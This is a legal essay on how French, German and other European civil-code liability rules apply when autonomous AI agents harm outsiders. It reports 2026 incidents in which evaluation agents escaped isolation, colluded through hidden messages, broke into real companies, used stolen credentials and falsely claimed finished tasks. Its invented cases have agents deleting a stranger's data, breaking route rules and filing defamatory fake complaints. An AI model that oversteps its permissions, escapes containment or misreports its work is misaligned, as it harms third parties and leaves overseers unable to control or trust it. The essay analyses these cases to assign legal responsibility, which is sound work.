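# Whether civil-law liability rules for operators fit harms caused by autonomous AI agents

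## AI agents, the people behind them, and how civil codes assign losses

Civil liability, which English-speaking lawyers call tort, is the part of private law that determines when a person who has suffered a loss can make someone else pay for it. In continental Europe, its basic rules are in civil codes, such as the French code of 1804 and the German code in force since 1900, and cover claims between people who have no contract with each other. The drafters of those codes had careless workmen, runaway horses and collapsing buildings in mind. Courts and legislatures later extended the rules to railways, cars and medicines. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks without supervision, raise the question of whether the rules can be extended again, because an agent can harm a stranger through an act that no human chose or ordered.

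Lawyers disagree about how hard the question is. In *Liability for AI Agents*, an article mostly on American law, Herbosch (2025) argues that scholars overstate how new it is. He thinks AI agents largely resemble other products, and that courts have met similar puzzles before, for instance in medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain how a treatment affected a patient's recovery. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) are less confident in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*. They write that when neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it, it can be difficult to say which of them should be held responsible, or whether anyone should.

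### Agents and the parties behind them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world without a person approving each step. For example, an agent can move files to a new server, whereas a chatbot only explains how to do it. Conventional software, which engineers call scaffolding, lets the model browse the web, run code, send messages or steer a machine. No sharp threshold separates agents from other programs. Soder and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, with a system being more agentic when its goal is vaguer, its actions reach further and it is better able to adapt to changing circumstances.

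For a lawyer, the most important property of an AI agent is that neither its developer nor its deployer completely fixes its behaviour. In a conventional program, the programmer fixes the response to each input in advance, which Herbosch compares to a vending machine giving out a drink for a coin. When an AI agent causes damage, there is often no line of code or instruction that specified the damaging step.

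One agent usually involves several firms. The model provider trains the underlying model and sells access to it. The agent builder adds the scaffolding, tools and standing instructions, and sells the result as a product, such as a coding assistant or a delivery robot. The deployer, a term from the EU AI Act (the Union's 2024 regulation on AI), is the firm or person that uses the agent under its own authority. The user is the individual who types in the task, often an employee of the deployer. The outside victim has no contract with any of them and may not know that an agent was involved. One company can hold several of these roles at once, and "provider" alone can mean the firm that supplies the model or the one that supplies the finished system. Proposals for new liability rules often use the term "operator" instead, for whoever controls the risk of running a system and benefits from running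 it. The operator may be the deployer, the provider or both.

All of these firms influence what the agent does, and sometimes strangers do too. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks with email accounts, stored memory and the ability to run commands on a computer, while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The provider shaped the agents through training, and the owner (the person who set up the agent) shaped them through instruction files and permissions. But the agents also complied with people who had no authority over them, and they could rewrite their own instruction files. In a dispute over keeping something confidential, one agent disabled its whole email client without reliably checking that the sensitive information was gone. Other agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not.

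Soder and colleagues call the resulting legal difficulty the "many hands" problem, and the outside victim is the person least able to solve it. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use a self-driving car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is used in the treatment. A stranger whose data an agent deletes is like the patient, except that the patient knows which hospital to complain to.

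An injured party cannot sue the agent itself, because software has no legal personality under the European civil codes and owns no assets that could pay for the harm. Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, and a court has to do the same.

### Misalignment, malfunction and misuse

An AI agent can do the same damage through misuse, malfunction or misalignment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in which people tried to use the company's Claude models for fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. A system malfunctions when, for example, a camera fails or a program crashes halfway through a payment. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its makers and users intended. It may work very well, but it works towards the wrong end or reaches the right one by means that nobody would have approved.

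Some writers define misalignment more narrowly. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic described agentic misalignment as a model's pursuit of "its own motivation against a user's instructions", such as protecting another model. The broader definition also covers an agent that breaks into someone's computer to finish its assigned task. This second kind of conduct is the kind that has already hurt outsiders.

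Whether a harm came from misuse, malfunction or misalignment can affect how a victim proves fault. In a misuse case, someone meant to do harm, so the only question about the firms is whether they should have stopped that person. After a malfunction, experts can look for the part that broke and assess whether an inspection would have caught it. Misalignment may involve no wrongdoer and no broken part. The deployer can reply that it gave a lawful instruction, the agent builder that its software ran as designed, and the model provider that it never trained the model to do such a thing and could not have predicted it. All of these replies may be true. The victim then has to show that someone was careless anyway, or find a rule that imposes liability without proof of carelessness.

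### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents itself to measure their skill at cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for that purpose. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and went into Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test. In the process, they used accounts on four other services.

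According to OpenAI's fuller August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents with separate tasks had found ways to leave each other messages and worked together. They obtained "limited private data" and credentials to Hugging Face's messaging platform, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. An OpenAI team had seen some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand their significance. OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as misaligned with their assigned tasks and as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

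After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth. In each case, Anthropic was testing a model on an exercise built by an outside contractor. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

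One model attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another put a malicious software package into a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, including one belonging to a security company whose credentials the model then used to go further. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped once its reasoning concluded that the target was real. In the last case Anthropic found, an early version of another model broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions.

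In July, Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it called the conduct misaligned, citing biased reasoning (the models read the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue) and recklessness in pursuit of the task. The model behind the malicious package had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran it with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what a model believed from what the model wrote.

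A judge who reads an agent's logs could make the same mistake. Both descriptions also fit the facts, and Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. A claimant would probably do better to base the claim on the misconfiguration, which looks like ordinary carelessness, than on the model's character. This argument isn't available if nobody misconfigured anything.

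These accounts come from the companies concerned, though both brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. The tests ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Still, they involved real outsiders, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that such incidents have intensified the European debate over who should be responsible for harm, including harm caused during testing.

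In a much smaller incident, reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip on 18 July 2026 through a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case", as Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes it, and left the name and contact fields empty. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as "minimal". A person who did this on purpose might face prosecution, but a claim for damages would fail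 because it is hard to find anyone who lost anything.

### What a claimant has to establish

Under almost any civil code, a claim outside contract requires damage, among other elements. The loss must affect an interest that the law protects, such as bodily health or ownership of a thing. There must also be a causal link, meaning that the loss would not have occurred without the conduct or event in question and is not too remote from it. Remoteness could be disputed in Anthropic's incident, for example, because the malicious package reached the security company only through the company's own scanner, which installed such packages automatically.

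The claimant then needs a ground of liability, a reason why this defendant should pay. The defendant may raise a defence, for example that the victim was careless too, or that the loss came from force majeure, an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or resisted. For every element, the burden of proof determines who loses if a fact stays unclear. The claimant normally bears this burden for everything except the defences. With AI agents the burden is hard to meet, because the defendant usually holds the logs of what happened. Anthropic found its first three incidents by going through 141,006 test runs, and without its disclosure the victims might never have known whom to sue.

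The ground of liability is where the codes offer a choice of three routes.

Fault liability is the general rule. The defendant has to compensate the claimant only if it took less care than the situation required. The claimant may sue anyone in the chain, such as a deployer who gave the agent too many permissions or a provider who tested the model badly, but has to say what that defendant should have done differently.

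Product liability falls on the manufacturer of a defective product. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness, and can recover only for certain kinds of damage. The EU first harmonised these rules in a 1985 directive. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces it, expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 2026.

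Strict liability requires neither carelessness nor a defect. A person who keeps an animal, a vehicle or some other source of danger pays for the harm it causes. The reasoning is that whoever creates a special risk for their own benefit should bear the resulting losses. The rule is hard to apply to AI agents because legislatures tend to name the dangers it covers, and neither the French nor the German code names AI agents.

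Only the manufacturer's liability is largely the same across the EU. Other liability rules generally differ from one member state to the next, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy's summary of *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission by the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The same act by the same agent can therefore give a victim a claim in one member state but not in another.

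### Any loss, or a list of protected interests

The codes differ most in which interests they protect. Article 1240 of the French civil code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another to compensate for it, and article 1241 extends this duty to negligence and imprudence. Neither article lists protected interests, so lost profit counts as damage just as a broken leg does, provided that the loss is certain and follows directly from the fault. French judges limit claims mainly through those two conditions.

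Section 823(1) of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* protects "life, body, health, freedom, property or another right" against intentional or negligent injury. It does not list money as such, so people usually bear their own pure economic losses, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property.

The standard illustration is an excavator that cuts a power cable. *German Legal Materials*, the University of Texas School of Law's collection of translated judgments, lists the "cable cases" under a separate heading. If a nearby factory stands still for a day, its owner normally recovers nothing, because he has lost money but his property is unharmed. In 1964, the Federal Court of Justice allowed a hatchery's claim for eggs that spoiled in its incubator after such a power cut, because the eggs were property. The reason for this distinction is fear of endless liability,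 because one careless movement of an excavator can cause financial loss to everyone connected to the grid.

German law makes several exceptions. Judges have read "another right" to include an established and operating business, but they protect it only against interference aimed at the business, so a severed cable does not qualify. Section 823(2) adds liability for breaching a statute meant to protect others. Section 824 covers false statements of fact that endanger a person's credit or livelihood. Section 826 covers any kind of loss, but only if someone inflicted it intentionally and in a way that offends good morals, which is an awkward condition when no human intended the loss.

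This old disagreement matters more for AI agents than it did for cars. Much of the literature on AI liability deals with physical injury, but Herbosch points out that only a small fraction of AI applications could cause it. Most agents handle accounts, files, orders and messages, and their errors typically cause financial loss. Data deletion falls somewhere between physical damage and financial loss. In German law only a physical object can be property in the strict sense, so lawyers tend to treat deletion as damage to the disk that held the data. This helps a victim who owns the disk more than one who rents space in a data centre.

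### Three test cases

Three invented cases let us compare the routes on the same facts. In each, the deployer sets a lawful task, no hardware or software breaks down, and the agent uses a means that neither its makers nor its users wanted. The cases differ mainly in what the victim loses.

In the server case, a software firm uses a coding agent to repair a client's faulty data import. An agent builder supplied the agent, which runs on another company's model. An employee starts the task on a Friday evening and goes home. The agent runs short of storage and finds login details on a public web page, where a wholesaler's staff had left them by mistake. It uses them to enter the wholesaler's server and deletes the wholesaler's order records to make room. The wholesaler, which has no connection with the firm or its client, spends €30,000 restoring the data and loses €120,000 in profit while its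 business is down. The firm had given the agent no instructions about entering other people's systems.

In the robot case, a courier company runs delivery robots on pavements, and an agent plans and steers each robot's route. The robots' manufacturer built the agent on a model from an outside provider. The company's standing instructions forbid the robots to cross the forecourt of a railway station. One robot is running late, and the agent sends it across the forecourt to meet the delivery time. Its sensors and brakes work to specification, but the forecourt is crowded, and the robot knocks down a passer-by, who breaks her hip. She has medical costs, months without earnings, and pain. Every civil code protects people against this kind of loss.

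In the false report case, a seller of kitchen appliances asks an agent to raise its sales on an online marketplace within a month. The agent may change prices, rewrite product descriptions and send messages to the marketplace. It files a dozen complaints under invented customers' names, all falsely alleging that a competitor's kettle gives electric shocks. The marketplace suspends the competitor's listing for three weeks, and the competitor loses €80,000 in profit. Nobody is hurt and no object is damaged, so the loss is purely economic. A French court can treat it as damage like any other, but in Germany the list of protected interests in section 823(1) does not include purely economic loss, so the competitor needs another ground for its claim.

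## Proving that the operator was at fault

A fault claim under a civil code depends on what people did, so the wholesaler in the server case has to show that the carelessness of a particular person or firm led to the loss. Proof that the agent broke into its server is not enough on its own.

Under section 823(1) of the German code, the injury to a listed interest must also be unlawful. Section 276 defines negligence as a failure to take reasonable care. When the harm is indirect, as it is with an agent, German judges look for the breach of a safety duty. This duty requires anyone who creates or controls a source of danger to take the precautions that a prudent person in that line of business would think sufficient to protect others.

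Under articles 1240 and 1241 of the French code, judges compare the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person. Article 2043 of the Italian code is similarly general, but requires the damage to be "unjust". Italy's highest civil court used to treat damage as unjust only if it infringed a right. Since 1999 it has also accepted harm to other legally relevant interests, which brings Italian law closer to French than to German law.

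Belgium has the newest text, Book 6 of its civil code, which on 1 January 2025 replaced articles dating from 1804. Article 6.6 defines fault as the breach of a legal rule that requires or forbids particular conduct, or of the general duty to behave like a cautious and reasonable person in the same circumstances. It also lists factors that a judge may consider, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences, the cost and effort of avoiding the damage, the state of technology and science, and good professional practice. Judges in the other three countries consider much the same factors without a list. The list suits cases about AI agents quite well, although the explanatory documents for Book 6 mention AI only once, in a remark about product liability.

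### What a careful firm does with an agent

No statute now in force sets out in any detail how a firm should run an AI agent, so a judge has to work out the standard after the event, and the claimant has to argue for it. In 2019 the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies started from the duties that courts already impose on people who use machines: to choose the right system for the task and their own skills, to monitor it and to maintain it. It also divided the use of any tool into four decisions, each of which can be made carelessly: whether to do the task at all, whether to use a tool for it, which tool to use, and how to operate and supervise it.

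Few claimants will persuade a judge that it was careless to repair a data import or to use an agent for it. The choice of system matters more if nobody at the firm understands the system well enough to supervise it. In the Expert Group's example, an airline buys a plane with a new AI element in its autopilot, which in very rare circumstances can cause a crash unless the pilot switches it off. The airline has to learn about the feature, train its pilots and monitor the plane.

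The claimant's best argument is probably that the operator failed to limit the agent's permissions. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already ask for approval before the agent runs a command or makes a network request. A firm that switched such controls off would have to explain why. The small burden of taking precautions also counts against the firm, because listing the servers that an agent may contact takes minutes. But a firm that approves every step by hand gains little from using an agent, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Yao would require approval only before actions that are irreversible, affect outsiders, cost significant money or have legal consequences. A European judge could reasonably expect operators to do something similar.

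An operator's duty of care continues while the agent runs. In another of the Expert Group's examples, a retailer keeps flying delivery drones in a predictable storm, and one falls on a passer-by. The retailer is at fault for not stopping the flights. The equivalent for an AI agent is letting it carry on after signs of trouble, such as those an OpenAI team saw before the Hugging Face incident. It is much easier to call a firm negligent for ignoring such signs than for failing to foresee the first one. A firm could also be at fault for not installing a fix for a known problem, or for installing a new version of the model without any check, since it may behave differently from the version the firm tested.

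The agent builder and the model provider also have duties of care. The Expert Group wants producers to design and describe their products so that operators can fulfil their duties, and to keep monitoring the products after the sale. In Germany, fault can be easier to prove in a claim against a producer than in one against the deployer. Since a 1968 judgment about a faulty poultry vaccine, a manufacturer has had to disprove its own fault once the claimant has proved that the product was defective and caused the damage.

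The Expert Group says that courts in many countries have raised the duty of care so far that it is difficult to tell fault liability from strict liability. Courts could easily do the same for agents, because in hindsight there is nearly always some permission the firm could have withheld. This would help victims, but firms could not tell in advance how much care is enough, and a careful firm would gain little over a careless one.

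### Breach of a safety rule

Section 823(2) of the German code, on breach of a protective statute, can help claimants avoid some of this uncertainty. Only people whom the statute protects can claim, and they can recover purely financial loss if the statute is meant to prevent it. Liability still requires fault, but if the statute specifies precisely what to do, German judges tend to infer negligence from the breach.

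Belgian law makes it even easier for the claimant to prove fault, because breaching a precise rule is itself a fault unless the defendant has an excuse. If the rule only requires "appropriate" measures, however, the judge has to apply the standard of the cautious and reasonable person. The Czech code, which the Expert Group cites, presumes negligence when someone causes damage by breaching a legal obligation.

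The EU AI Act is the obvious statute to try, but a German court would first have to decide whether its duties protect individuals or only the public. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which belong to individuals, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, describes them as "public interests".

A precedent from the diesel emissions scandal favours victims. In March 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules on approving new car types also protect the individual buyer, and three months later Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed buyers to claim damages under section 823(2) for mere negligence. By analogy, a duty to supervise a dangerous AI system would probably protect a pedestrian's health, but is much less likely to protect a competitor's profits.

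The question is mostly theoretical for now, because the July amendments delayed the most useful duties. The dates in this table follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Duties in the AI Act | Who has them | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff | Providers and deployers | February 2025 (weaker since July 2026) |
| Prohibited practices | Providers and deployers | February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026 |
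| General-purpose AI models | Model providers | August 2025 |
| Transparency | Providers and deployers | August 2026, with a transition until 2 December 2026 for some existing systems |
| High-risk systems in listed areas of use | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules contain the deployer's duties to follow the instructions for use, arrange human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs, as well as the provider's duty to build in logging. A victim harmed in December 2026 cannot rely on any of these duties.

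Waiting until 2028 would not help the three victims much either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the listed areas include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. An agent that repairs databases or sells kettles probably falls outside them. The delivery robot is probably machinery, which the European Union has moved to a part of the Act's annex where sector-specific law applies and most of the Act does not apply directly. The amendments also exclude AI that only improves performance or automates a service from the definition of a safety component, and this exclusion might cover a route planner. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply also stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

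Among the duties already in force, AI literacy applies most broadly to deployers. They once had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they now only have to take measures that help staff develop this knowledge, and need not guarantee any particular level. A firm that did nothing would breach this duty, but the wholesaler would still have to show that a training course would have kept the agent out of its server.

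The transparency duties protect people who deal with an AI system without knowing it. In the false report case, these might include the marketplace's staff, but they do not include the competitor. The duties for general-purpose models bind only the model provider, and the strictest of them concern large-scale risks, so they are a poor basis for a claim by one wholesaler.

A firm that complies with the Act can still be at fault. Belgium's Court of Cassation has held that railway companies building unguarded level crossings must take due care as well as obey the regulations. The Act's future rules on oversight and logging may help victims even before 2027. A judge could treat those rules, or the technical standards behind them, as evidence of what careful professionals do, even though neither binds anyone yet.

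### When everyone was careful

If every person involved took due care, a fault claim fails, however badly the agent behaved, because only a person can be at fault. The agent's lack of understanding is no longer the main obstacle. French courts have been willing since 1984 to find fault in children too young to understand what they did, and Belgium's Book 6 no longer expressly requires a wrongdoer to have acted knowingly and freely. An employer may be liable for an employee's wrongdoing, but an agent is not an employee.

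Beckers and Teubner, in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, argue that nobody is liable under current law if the people involved acted carefully. This is true of fault liability, but the codes also contain strict liability rules that do not depend on care. The Expert Group argued more cautiously that if the law permits the use of a system and its developer applied state-of-the-art knowledge, the system's later choices may not be attributable to any flaw in its original design. The claimant can then argue only that somebody should not have released the system or used it in that place. This gap is likely to matter more over time, because carelessness will cause a smaller share of accidents as firms adopt the obvious precautions.

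A careless firm can also escape liability if its carelessness may have made no difference. Suppose the software firm should have restricted the agent's internet access, but the experts think there is only a 60% chance that the restriction would have worked. The Expert Group notes that most civil-law systems require the judge to be certain of causation or to consider it highly probable. The wholesaler would probably get nothing in Germany. Under Article 6.22 of the Belgian code, it would instead receive compensation in proportion to the probability that the fault caused the damage, here 60% of €150,000, or €90,000. French judges can reach a similar result by compensating the loss of a chance.

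This rule could be useful in cases involving AI agents, because experts will often disagree about whether a precaution would have stopped the agent. But the rule applies only after the claimant has proved a fault.

### Logs and the burden of proof

A claimant who is a stranger to the defendant will find it hard to get the defendant's logs and instructions, because continental courts have nothing like American pre-trial discovery. German judges can require a defendant to explain facts that only it knows, and article 145 of the French code of civil procedure lets a judge secure evidence before a lawsuit begins, but the claimant needs to know roughly what to ask for. If nobody has set the standard of care, the claimant must also prove what it should be, usually with expensive experts.

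The Expert Group proposed that defendants should bear the consequences of missing evidence. It said producers should have to build logging into a technology if logs are typically essential for finding out whether one of the technology's risks caused the harm, and if the cost and the effect on other people's rights are proportionate. A self-driving car should keep logs, but a talking doll should not, because it would have to record children's conversations.

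If the log is missing or the defendant refuses to disclose it, the court should presume that the log would have proved the claimant's point, unless the defendant shows otherwise. In the group's example, two self-driving cars exchange signals about which will enter a lane first, and then collide. One owner refuses to disclose her car's data, so the court presumes that her car signalled the other to go first and then went first itself. An operator who has to pay only because the product kept no log could recover the money from the producer.

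The Expert Group also wanted to shift the burden of proving fault if the defendant had broken a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if proving the standard of care and its breach would be disproportionately difficult or expensive. It considered the opposite presumption, that a firm that follows the safety rules is not at fault, but rejected it because the technology changes faster than the rules. Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia already presume fault in general, so they need no such reform. The Commission has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, which contained a related presumption, so victims elsewhere depend on the judge's willingness to draw conclusions from missing records.

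A presumption about missing logs helps most when nobody knows why an accident happened, and it helps victims of misalignment less. The wholesaler might receive a complete log, showing how the agent found the login details and which records it deleted, and still have to prove that the software firm should have prevented this. A careful firm would willingly produce such a log. Records of commands and network connections are better evidence than the agent's account of what it believed, as Anthropic learned from its incidents.

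Yao proposes to get more out of the logs by using the record of the interaction between human and agent to decide who is responsible. The court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a human set an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

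Yao compares a user whose agent used unauthorised means to reach the user's goal to a client who hires an independent contractor. Responsibility then tends to fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained. If the agent substituted a goal of its own, the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. Missing or selective logs would count against whoever controlled the logging.

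In all three test cases, a court could probably use the log to trace every step from the lawful task to the harm. The coding agent, for example, deleted the records to free storage it needed to repair the data import. All three cases would therefore count as unauthorised means under Yao's test, and the court would look for the missing confirmation step. French and German judges could consider that as part of due care.

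The rest of the proposal is harder to transfer. The doctrines behind it are American, as Yao acknowledges, and nobody has yet tested the proposal against court decisions. The most likely defendant also controls the main evidence. The comparison with a contractor helps little when one firm set both the goal and the permissions, as the software firm did.

### The three cases in France and Germany

In the server case, a French court would probably find the software firm at fault. The firm gave an agent open internet access and the power to delete data, and left it unattended from Friday evening. A professional could be expected to recognise the risk, particularly after the incidents of 2026. The wholesaler could claim the €30,000 for restoring its data and the €120,000 in lost profit, but the court would probably reduce the award because the wholesaler's staff had left the login details on a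 public page. If the firm had confined the agent properly and the agent had found a way out that no careful professional would have guarded against, the claim would fail.

A German court would assess the firm's care in much the same way, but the wholesaler must also show harm to a protected interest. According to the Expert Group, section 90 of the German code limits property to physical objects, and the Austrian code has no such limit. If the wholesaler owns the server, it can rely on the damage to the disk, an argument that a higher regional court in Karlsruhe accepted in 1995. It can then also recover its lost profit, because that loss follows from damage to property.

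If the wholesaler rents storage from a cloud company, it probably has no claim under section 823(1) unless the court recognises another protected right in the data. Under section 823(2), a victim can base a claim on the German criminal offence of unlawfully deleting data, but that offence requires intent, and no human intended the deletion.

Such different results for the same lost records are hard to justify. The Expert Group proposed allowing compensation for damaged data if the wrongdoer interfered with a property right in the storage medium or a similar right, broke a criminal law or another binding rule meant to prevent such damage, or intended harm. It did not want to treat data as property in general, because everyone constantly accesses and changes data that others control. Even under this proposal, the wholesaler with rented storage would have to find a rule that the software firm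 itself had broken.

In the robot case, the dispute is about whether the courier company took enough care. The company will say that it told the robots to keep off the forecourt. The passer-by will reply that a written instruction to an AI agent is a weak precaution, and that the company should have used a geofence, a fixed boundary in software that the agent cannot override. She has a good chance in both countries if the robots offered this function and the company left it off, or if earlier logs show robots crossing the forecourt and nobody reacted. If the geofence was on and the agent got around it in a way nobody could have expected, she loses her claim against the company. In France she would probably not rely on fault at all, because the rules on liability for things are more favourable to her.

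The false report case has a real parallel. Yao cites a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after his project rejected its contribution. The person running the agent had reportedly given it broad freedom and had not read the post. Yao thinks this person's liability should depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

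The appliance seller had likewise allowed its agent to write to the marketplace without review, under pressure to raise sales within a month. A French court could well find this negligent, and the competitor could then recover its €80,000. French judges also treat disparaging a competitor as a fault under article 1240, even without intent.

In Germany, the competitor could try suing under section 824 of the civil code, which covers false statements of fact that the speaker knew or should have known were false. The German statute against unfair competition has a similar rule for competitors. But the seller did not know that anyone had made a statement, so under either rule the court would have to treat messages that an agent wrote under invented names as the seller's own. If the court refused, the competitor could complain only of poor supervision, and the code does not normally provide compensation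 for purely financial loss caused by careless supervision.

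## Code rules on helpers, animals, things and dangerous activities

The competitor in the false report case would have a much easier claim if the seller were liable for what the agent did, and not only for how the seller supervised it. Civil codes contain many rules of this type. An employer pays for an employee's wrong, a keeper pays for a dog's bite, and the owner of a boiler pays when it explodes, often without having been careless. To use one of these rules, the claimant has to fit the agent into a category written for something else, or persuade a judge to extend it.

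Nobody knows how willing judges will be to apply these rules to AI agents. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) found no judgments yet in which the special features of AI had caused the expected problems. In the Commission's public consultation, 85% of the citizens who answered thought it uncertain how national liability rules would apply to AI, while 52% of the businesses disagreed.

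### Helpers

Under section 831 of the German code, a person who uses a helper to perform a task (the principal) must compensate third parties for damage that the helper unlawfully causes while performing it. The helper must be subject to the principal's instructions, as an employee is, but need not have been careless. The principal avoids liability by proving that it took due care in choosing the helper and in any supervision or equipment that the task called for, or that the damage would have happened even with that care. Liability therefore still depends on the principal's fault, but the judge presumes that fault until the principal disproves it.

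Under article 1242(5) of the French code and article 2049 of the Italian code, principals are liable for their employees' wrongs even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. A French principal avoids liability only if the employee acted outside the job, without authorisation and for a purpose unrelated to the job. All three conditions must be met, so a principal remains liable for an employee who breaks the rules to get the work done.

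If article 1242(5) covered agents, this exception would rarely help a deployer. The coding agent in the server case was not authorised to enter the wholesaler's server, but it did so to finish the data import. The exception might apply to an agent that sabotaged its task to protect another model, because that purpose is unrelated to its job.

All three rules require the helper to be a person. To remove this obstacle, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed that a firm using an autonomous system as it would use a human helper should be as liable for the system as it would be for the human. The group called this the principle of functional equivalence. Without it, a firm could avoid liability by replacing its staff with machines.

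The proposal would leave each country's helper rules as they are, so the same agent would still expose a French firm to more liability than a German one. In Germany, the victim would gain the reversed burden of proof, which is useful if the logs are missing, but a careful deployer would still win by showing that it had bought a leading product, tested it and monitored the logs.

The Expert Group gives the example of a surgical robot that injures a patient through a malfunction nobody could have foreseen, although the hospital has taken every possible precaution. The group thought the hospital should be liable "in any case", but under section 831 it would not be, since it can prove that it took care. A German patient would have to rely on section 278, the stricter rule for helpers in contracts, which would not help a stranger who has no contract with the hospital.

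Under other codes, liability would depend on what sort of helper an agent is. Section 1315 of the Austrian code makes principals liable to strangers for helpers who are unfit for the task, or whom the principal knows to be dangerous. An agent with a published record of breaking into other people's systems might qualify, but the first victim of a new model would probably receive no compensation.

In Poland, a principal is strictly liable under article 430 for the fault of a subordinate. For other helpers, article 429 frees the principal from liability if it chose the helper carefully or gave the task to a professional. A deployer would therefore argue that its AI agent is a professional contractor rather than a subordinate, as the victim would claim. The victim has the better argument, since an agent has no business of its own, carries no insurance and continually takes instructions.

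### What standard a machine can fail

Most rules on liability for helpers apply only if the helper did something wrong. A machine has no duties, so a judge needs some other standard for its conduct. The Expert Group reached no final conclusion on this, but found it most convincing to hold machines to the standard for human helpers at first. Once machines are better than people at preventing harm, they would be compared with similar technology on the market instead.

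A surgical robot clearly falls short if it makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made. The case is harder if the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made. The group would then ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, as it would with an outdated X-ray machine. That is a question about the hospital's own duty of care, which the helper rule was meant to make unnecessary.

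Misalignment cases are often easier to judge than surgical ones. A human programmer who used a stranger's login details to delete the stranger's records would plainly have acted wrongly, and a court could find this without statistics on how often programmers do it. A salesman who falsely reported a dozen electric shocks would also plainly have acted wrongly.

The second half of the proposal is riskier. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that all the leading agents might share a tendency to break into other people's systems. If they do, comparing one agent with another would excuse the conduct because it is common. A deployer could also argue that its agent causes fewer total losses than human staff would, even though hardly any employee would commit the act in question. It would be better to judge the harmful act by the human standard and consider average performance only when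 deciding whether the deployer chose a suitable product.

A legal system can impose liability without a standard of conduct. In France, for example, parents have had to pay since 2001 for damage that their child's act directly caused, even if the act wasn't wrongful. If a similar rule applied to AI agents, judges wouldn't have to compare an agent's conduct with a human helper's, but deployers would have to pay even for harm that a blameless employee could have caused.

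Wendehorst points out in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that extending the helper rule to machines helps the victim only if a human helper would have been liable for the same act. This comparison with a human helper is an advantage in the false report case, because German law protects competitors against false factual claims. An extended helper rule would therefore cover some purely financial losses, which most of the rules on dangerous things do not.

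### Animals and vehicles

Animals look like a better comparison for an agent than employees do. A dog pursues goals that its keeper did not set, and may bite someone even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Under section 833 of the German code, the keeper has to pay if an animal kills or injures a person or damages a thing. German judges also require that the harm result from the danger typical of animals, namely that they behave unpredictably and of their own accord. An agent that finds its own harmful way to reach a goal would meet this condition more easily than one that crashed.

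The keeper can usually be identified. According to a guide to German law by the Lifescape Project, people keep an animal if they take responsibility for its care, supervision or control, for example by feeding, housing or fencing it. A wolf in a wildlife park has a keeper, but a stray dog may have none, and then only the general rules apply. On this test, OpenAI would count as the keeper in the Hugging Face incident because it was running the agents. Under Article 1243 of the French code, the owner or user of an animal remains liable even after it has strayed or escaped. An agent that kept running on computers nobody admitted to controlling might have no keeper, like a stray dog.

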